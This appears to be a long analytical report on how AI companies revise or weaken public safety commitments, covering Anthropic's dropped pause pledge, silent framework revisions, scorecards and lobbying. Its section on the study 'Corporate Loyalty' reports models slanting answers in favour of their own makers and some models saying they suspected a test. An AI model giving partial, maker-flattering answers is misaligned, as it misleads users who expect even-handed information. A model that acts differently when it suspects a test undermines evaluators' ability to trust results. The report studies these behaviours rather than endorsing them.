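In the online discussion that followed, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said on "more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to a mast. According to the critic, employees had at most cautioned that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, and had never said that it applied only if other companies adopted something similar. Another participant said people had relied on the promise, including in decisions about their careers.

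Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few details he had seen about who had promised what to whom. He had mostly seen one quotation, whose author says critics have misread it. He also pointed out that in earlier writing he had discussed escape clauses and treated regulation, not voluntary pauses, as the goal. The critic who remembered the dozen conversations agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent. Another critic was less sure, and cited a passage in which Karnofsky wrote that companies would delay AI "if needed" without mentioning rivals. Later in the same document, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause.

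The critics are relying on memory, and their account is hard to check without names, dates or messages. Anthropic has supplied stronger evidence for it. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company wrote that the previous policy committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The critics had read the policy the same way, but this description is inaccurate, because version 2.0 included an exception based on what other developers did. If Anthropic could overlook that exception when summarising its own policy, outsiders can hardly be blamed for overlooking it too.

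Some critics went further and argued that Anthropic had never really committed to anything, because its leaders could rewrite the policy whenever they thought a pause was a bad idea. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could not change the policy at any time, since the rewrite had taken him a year of hard work. Changing the policy was clearly difficult, but the obstacles were inside the company, where outsiders could neither see them nor add to them.

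### The belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier

An older dispute concerns whether Anthropic promised not to push AI capabilities forward. Some early supporters believed it would build models for study that were about as good as the best available, but no better.

The documented statements are weaker than that. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained its first Claude model in early 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. The essay explains a motive and a past decision, but contains no promise to stay behind other labs. A year later, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests.

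The stronger promise, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, is known mainly from people's recollections. One participant in the RSP discussion wrote that Amodei had made it to early investors, but gave no source. The critic who described the dozen conversations had raised the subject with Anthropic staff, many of whom denied that the company had broken any such promise. According to the critic, they contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to. If this is right, it helps explain the anger in 2026, because staff had offered the pause commitment as the firm promise, in place of a vague one that critics already thought broken.

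Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes leading the field as a trade-off. He writes that Anthropic can do more to pull other companies towards good practices when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that the company has handled this imperfectly, and has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. This strategy is coherent but hard to reconcile with a promise to stay behind. Without a record of what he told investors, it is unclear whether he changed his mind or never held the view they remember.

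### Why GovAI warmed to the change

GovAI's two authors at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0. They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a famous promise. They think a Risk Report that discloses high risk while justifying a release will cause less outcry than a broken promise would.

They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because no other leading company gave a structured explanation of why it had decided to proceed, or covered its internal models.

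They are comfortable partly because they already doubted the promise. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they knew about the escape clause. Someone who had believed the promise, and perhaps taken a job because of it, lost more. Their comparison also starts in February 2026, so it could show that Anthropic chose well among poor options, but not that it should have made the promise in 2023.

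Critics also object that Anthropic still evaluates its own work in most cases. They say it could have made promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of safety staffing or board approval for very capable models. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

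### Which kind of gap this was

There is no good evidence that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. No private records from that year are public, and Anthropic later built and activated costly ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its models required them, which counts against insincerity.

The promise more likely outlasted some of the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy before it agreed. One senior employee's doubts don't establish the company's view, and nobody outside knows when its leaders were persuaded. But for part of that year, Anthropic was probably telling the public it would pause while people in charge of the policy thought it shouldn't.

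The February 2026 change was a thorough and mostly open revision. The October 2024 change seems worse, though it was much smaller on paper. Until then, outsiders were nearly right to think that Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The change made that belief wrong, but Anthropic told them in its changelog that the commitment was intact.

### The delay of November 2026

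Nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision.

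His reasoning was close to that of the old RSP. Anthropic set a standard for safeguards, found that it had not met that standard and put off training. It had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause, and it used that freedom here. This weakens the suspicion that it dropped the pause commitment because it would never delay training.

It does not show that Anthropic would have kept the old promise, though. On Karnofsky's account, that promise might have required the company to pause for years, at a time it did not choose. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A reader of the 2023 policy could at least look up what was supposed to trigger a pause, whereas a pause now depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

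Anthropic's view of its situation had also changed since February. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman of OpenAI and Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. A company gives up less by slowing down if it expects its rivals to slow down a little too.

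Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that this estimate comes from the group's model and that the group thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the delay would matter more as a precedent than for the time it gained.

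Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. His median estimates are that, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to about 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

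Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. That is only weak protection, because employees could honestly disagree about whether the same events were a pause or a normal gap.

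Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The November delay was neither predictable nor, so far, verifiable. It would become better evidence if Anthropic published the standard it was trying to meet and then extended the delay if it still fell short in January.

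### Meta's open models

Meta's retreat from openness was less formal. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter arguing that open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, were best for developers, Meta and the world. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, then its most capable model, the same day.

He was frank about the commercial reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. If many developers used Llama, their tools and improvements would benefit Meta. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not make money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away.

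Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but not those of the largest model it had announced. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta said its position had not changed and that it had always developed a mix of open and closed models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

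It is hard to call this a broken promise. Zuckerberg had argued for openness while making few firm commitments about future models, and even in 2024 he had said in an interview that Meta might withhold a model if releasing it became irresponsible. But unlike Anthropic, Meta never announced a change of policy, and its claim that nothing had changed was hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2024 letter.

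Readers could have predicted from Meta's commercial argument for open models, more easily than from its enthusiasm for them, that the company would become less open once it had a model it preferred to keep to itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave readers much less warning that the company would undo its pause commitment. Anthropic later did so because of what rivals would do, which the policy had considered only in an exception for emergencies.

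## Coding studies: comparing published promises with later texts and conduct

Anthropic's pause commitment was famous, so people noticed when the company dropped it. Most promises in a safety framework are little known, and a lab can change dozens of them in one revision without public comment. Coding studies can catch these smaller changes. Researchers write rules for classifying promises or conduct, apply the same rules to every lab and count the results. The researchers don't need a lawsuit or a leak, but they can only count what labs publish or what outsiders can test.

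### Measuring silent revision

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve labs that had published one. The 43 texts included nine files that labs had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected any accounts the labs had published of their changes. Most labs published a changelog or an announcement, and Anthropic sometimes published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. xAI published no account of its changes.

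Seven labs had issued at least one new version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones, across twelve revisions. The coding has four steps:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version and find its counterpart in the later one. Then look for commitments that appear only in the later version.
2. Decide whether each change is material, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the lab discloses or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone does not count.
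3. Record whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment. A change that does both counts as weakening.
4. Read only the lab's account, and decide whether it would tell someone that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The last step, judging whether a lab announced a change, is the hardest. In its 2026 changelog, Meta stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that change as announced. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu counted this change as partially announced because a reader could tell that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions could become less frequent.

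In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version provided only for outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI's changelog listed twelve changes but not this one.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a lab's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways, because people can reasonably disagree about partial announcements. If A is the number of announced changes, P the number of partially announced ones and S the number of silent ones, then:

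Strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

Lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

In OpenAI's revision, A was 18, P was 14 and S was 10. The strict rate is therefore 24 out of 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 out of 42, or 24%.

### What labs announced

The labs accounted for their changes in eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the labs announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share of unannounced changes was 64% under the strict rate, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% under the lenient rate, which does not. A reader of the accounts would know roughly where to look for the partially announced changes, about a third of the total, but would have to compare the two texts to find out what had changed.

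| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
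| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |

The other four revisions, all xAI's, contained 88 material changes, which Zhu left out of the rates because there was no account to compare them with. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions that came with redlines, and including them would lower the rates.

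Although Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, it left out 27 of the 86 material changes and only partially announced another 31. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved the security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. Anthropic was open about giving up the pause commitment, but much less thorough about the rest of the policy.

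Labs that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of this.

Some changes are even harder to spot because the lab keeps the same version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file with a different text that was still called version 1.1. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, but the replacement covered only those that exceeded them.

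### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

The three-to-one ratio of weakenings to strengthenings doesn't measure how the frameworks changed as a whole, because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that the labs added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all the changes. The count also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as halving the number of review meetings.

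Labs were less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although some of these had only two or four strengthenings. The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which had the lowest strict rate of any revision. Google DeepMind fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

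However, the difference almost disappears under the lenient rate, which is 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Labs mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they less often made clear that a commitment had weakened than that one had strengthened. This is milder than hiding bad news altogether, and it supports Zhu's explanation, decoupling, less strongly than the strict figures suggest.

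### A worked example: RSP 3.0 to 3.1

In April 2026, Anthropic published version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a redline, a changelog and a short entry on its web page. Zhu traced 61 commitments across the previous version and this one. Anthropic made five material changes, weakening four commitments and adding one, and left the other 56 unchanged.

| What the reader has | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
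|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline, changelog and web page | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Changelog and web page only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |

The partially announced change was to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports. Anthropic mentioned the subject in the changelog but not the direction of the change. The unannounced change was to the comparison that determines when a Risk Report must cover an internal model.

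With only five changes, the percentages matter less than the fact that two would have been easy to miss. A redline also has limits. This one had 15 edits, six of them editorial, and a reader would have had to work out which of the other nine mattered and in which direction. Zhu scores every redline zero because all the edits are visible, and concedes that this is partly circular.

Redlines are easy to produce, since software can generate one by comparing two files. Anthropic has published them for five revisions, more than any other lab in the study, but not for version 3.0, which had 86 material changes.

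### How far to trust the coding

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first pass of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 commitments individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. No second person coded the texts independently. Instead, Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times, re-examined every commitment where any repeat disagreed, and had two other Claude models code a sample of 50.

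These checks show that Claude models can apply the rules fairly consistently, but not that the rules or the answers are right. But on the choice between announced, partially announced and silent, the two other models scored only about 0.6 for agreement with the final codes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

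Rechecking lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate therefore seems fairly reliable, but the lenient rate depends heavily on how far a vague changelog line counts as announcing a change.

Anthropic's model coded the policies of both Anthropic and its rivals, which is also awkward. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's two revisions in the table have some of the highest shares of weakened commitments. Without Anthropic, the overall share falls from 75% to 67%.

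Individual codes can also be disputed. Zhu coded the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy as silently replacing the commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But version 2.2, published seven months later, still contained a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced its security. Another coder might have matched the original commitment to that promise and judged the change smaller. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the rates.

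Nobody has made the same calculation for standards in other regulated industries, so a strict rate of 64% could be unusually bad or normal.

### Changed texts and changed practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, which placed third.

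Two labs revised their frameworks while the research was under way. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August 2025, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September.

| Lab | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Promised outside testing of its safeguards | Said it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
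| Google DeepMind | Named three councils that oversee the framework | "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors' models | May take into account how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

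According to Zhu, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. That is a strange description of a change that removed the only number from one of them. The company may have decided that doubling was the wrong test, but the announcement did not say so.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a change in a lab's published text doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice. A lab might improve its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, and Google DeepMind's three councils may still meet as before. The researchers lowered the labs' scores anyway, because the point of a framework is to let outsiders check what a company has promised. They contrast these revisions with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which came with extensive reasons.

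Labs also sometimes leave a promise in place and don't keep it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's performance on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft of the framework. The August version dropped those thresholds. The order of events looks bad for xAI, but the company may have had other reasons to think the thresholds were poor. It published no explanation of the revision, so outsiders can't assess its reasons.

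### Scoring conduct against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied what companies have disclosed about their conduct. They broke the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored 16 companies on evidence available by the end of 2024.

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and privacy, and protect children. Each of these promises became an indicator. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

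Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. However, Apple signed only in July 2024 and had five months to produce evidence, while the others had at least fifteen.

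The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. The study gives this average as both 17% and 23% because it scores one company, Palantir, at zero in the text but gives it full marks in the charts.

A zero means only that the researchers found no evidence in the company's own publications, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero because it thought describing its defences would help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

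Full marks do not prove good conduct either. Most companies got 100% for watermarking, which helps people identify AI-made sound and images, but some of them had no models that produced sound or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. By then it had disbanded its superalignment team, which several insiders said had never received the computing power it was promised.

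Some companies had declared that they were meeting the commitments. Meta argued that publishing information about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. The promise was to work towards sharing information with companies and governments, so the researchers' reading seems better, but the text did not rule out Meta's.

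The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because companies may already have been doing much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because they signed.

### Scorecards in 2026

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six categories.

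| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which covers a company's strategy, research and controls for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Publishing a document is much easier than solving the problem it describes, so a study that scores only disclosure will make companies look better prepared than they are.

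The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Side-by-side comparisons of the texts suggest that four labs weakened their pledges in quite different ways. Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause training and explained why. Meta now allows itself to release some high-risk models after adding safeguards, and stated this in its changelog. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each revised their pledges to take competitors' actions into account.

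The grades are less repeatable than yes-or-no indicators because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. A company's grade depends partly on its opinions and its willingness to cooperate, since the indicators include whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

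Rankings depend heavily on what researchers measure. Google DeepMind came third in the index and third in the White House study, but fifth of twelve, just behind Meta, when Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of its framework. They attribute this to its frequent use of words like "may". Anthropic led both 2025–26 assessments and came second to OpenAI in the White House study. Agreement across such different methods is better evidence than any single score, though companies that publish a lot score better in all three.

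*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces many of these difficulties to the voluntary system, in which labs define safety, test themselves, interpret the results and revise their own commitments. Outsiders who score the labs must rely mostly on material the labs choose to release.

### Counting words

Wilfley and colleagues studied vocabulary instead of promises, tracking 75 concepts in OpenAI's web articles from December 2015 to July 2025. Words about safety rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, while "risk" rose from 45 to 203 to 386 over the same years. Words about ethics never appeared more than seven times in a year.

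OpenAI used the language of ethics more often in its research papers than in its web articles, which address the general public. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 17% of the 180 publications the researchers reviewed, compared with 4% of web articles.

Even the labels on the articles were a poor guide to their content. Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. OpenAI also changed the labels over time, moving a 2023 article on planning for AGI from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

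The word counts can be misleading because they are totals, which rise when OpenAI publishes more. "Policy" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is the rule by which an AI chooses its actions. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, probably because many of OpenAI's articles were then about reinforcement learning. More importantly, a company can write about safety more often without promising anything.

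### Testing how models talk about their makers

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested conduct that outsiders can observe without a company's help. Several labs have promised that their models will be fair. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid steering users by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics, and xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking".

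The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 prompts. Other models rated how favourable each answer was. One story was about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. When asked what the user should do differently in light of the story, Claude Opus 4.7 advised against any significant change.

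One such answer proves little, because the story may not have deserved a strong reaction. Finke and Casper therefore compared how each company's models discussed their own maker with how they discussed other companies, adjusting for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was with every company. The difference is the partiality score. If, after these adjustments, a model's answers average 0.40 for favourability when the story is about another company and 0.55 when it is about its own maker, its partiality score is 0.15.

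xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The effects for Anthropic and OpenAI are small, and no user would notice them in a single conversation, but they are very unlikely to be chance.

At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could mean the problem is going away, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models said they suspected the user was testing them, usually with news from after their training.

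Whether this breaks a promise depends on the wording. Anthropic's line on even-handedness is about politics and social issues, so it doesn't cover a billing complaint. But in the same document, Anthropic says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, which does seem to cover it. OpenAI's rule is broad enough to cover it too.

### From counts to reasons

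Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the bias, none of which they tested. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, in which case its public statements about fairness were misleading. It may have caused the bias by accident, for instance by training on documents its own staff wrote. Or a model may have developed a tendency to protect its maker on its own. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to be "quite cautious" about harming the company's reputation, which gives some support to the idea of deliberate training. But that passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, which need not include giving an honest opinion of a news story.

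Users could see identical answers in all three cases, and silent revisions raise the same difficulty. A lab may leave a weakened commitment out of its changelog because it hopes nobody will notice, because the person writing the changelog didn't know about it, or because everyone involved thought it trivial. Labs' vagueness about weakenings makes forgetfulness less likely overall, but someone would have to see the changelog's drafts or question its writers to tell whether a particular omission was deliberate or honest.

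## Lobbying records and law: what regulators are told and how they respond

Companies also explain themselves to lawmakers, and governments sometimes have to release what companies send them. These documents show what a company asked for, and when, from people who could grant it, so outsiders can compare the requests with what the company's leaders were saying in public at the time. They are weaker evidence of motives, because lobbyists write to persuade.

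### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). He was milder in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he asked the government to "consider" licensing or registration for models above a crucial threshold, with testing before release and publication of the results. Registration may involve little more than telling the regulator about a model, whereas a regulator can refuse a licence.

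Five weeks after the hearing, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts strict requirements, including human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked officials to drop an amendment covering AI that generates text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

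The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can want licences for future models and light rules for existing ones. OpenAI wrote the paper before it launched ChatGPT, and GPT-3 would probably have been well below any threshold Altman had in mind eight months later. OpenAI told Perrigo that officials had asked for its comments, that the draft law had changed a lot since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

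OpenAI's critics had a better argument about the paper itself. In it, OpenAI described its safety measures at length and appeared to suggest that these measures should keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that companies boast about such measures but refuse when someone proposes making them a legal minimum. A company can have an honest reason to refuse, since proving compliance to an official can cost more than the safety measure itself. OpenAI raised a similar concern when it asked to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without a long assessment first.

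Altman's other statements from May 2023 are more revealing than the 2022 paper because he made them in the same month as his Senate testimony. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and later said it had no plans to leave. So he was objecting to a detailed law that was close to passing while praising a licensing agency that nobody had drafted a law to create, and support for a hypothetical law commits the speaker to very little.

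When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, observed that he barely mentioned AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023. The hearing was about competition with China, which explains some of the difference. But when Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. This conflicts with his earlier licensing proposal, since a licence is a form of prior approval. Because he made both statements in public, they are better evidence that he changed his position than that he was hiding one.

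### Two California bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government rather than states should regulate the most serious risks, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill only asked large labs to do what they had already promised. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there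 was an actual bill. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. Its preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. This argument matched what Zuckerberg was saying in public that summer, and it also suited Meta's commercial interests.

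Anthropic first asked for amendments that would focus the bill on punishing companies whose carelessness caused a catastrophe, and remove most powers to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted some of its changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. The amendments it had requested were in some tension with Anthropic's own policy at the time, which was all about taking precautions before harm occurred. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe those precautions. That is a reasonable worry, but the request also meant that Anthropic would judge whether its own precautions were sufficient.

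Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules once they had signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that states could not do tests requiring national security expertise, and that duplicate rules would burden American companies competing with China.

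The proposal would have let a developer satisfy California's requirements by signing the EU Code. The Code is in several ways stricter than SB 53, so the proposal did not reject safety rules in general, but California could not have acted if a developer broke its commitments under the Code. The final law lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules in some circumstances by following federal ones instead (DLA Piper, 2025), but they must still meet its other requirements.

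### Pre-emption and political money

When the White House asked for ideas for an AI action plan in early 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies partner voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI bills. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on the most capable models, which is known as federal pre-emption. Anthropic asked for federal testing of models for national security risks and for tighter export controls on chips.

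That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei publicly called it too blunt and proposed a federal transparency law, which he said could eventually replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In 2023, Altman asked for a binding American safety rule for the most capable models. In 2024, OpenAI told California to leave safety to the federal government, and in 2025 it asked the federal government to make its part voluntary. Each of these later requests has a respectable argument behind it, but together they are harder to reconcile with Altman's, because granting both would have left no such rule in place.

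| Company | Public position | Requests to lawmakers | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
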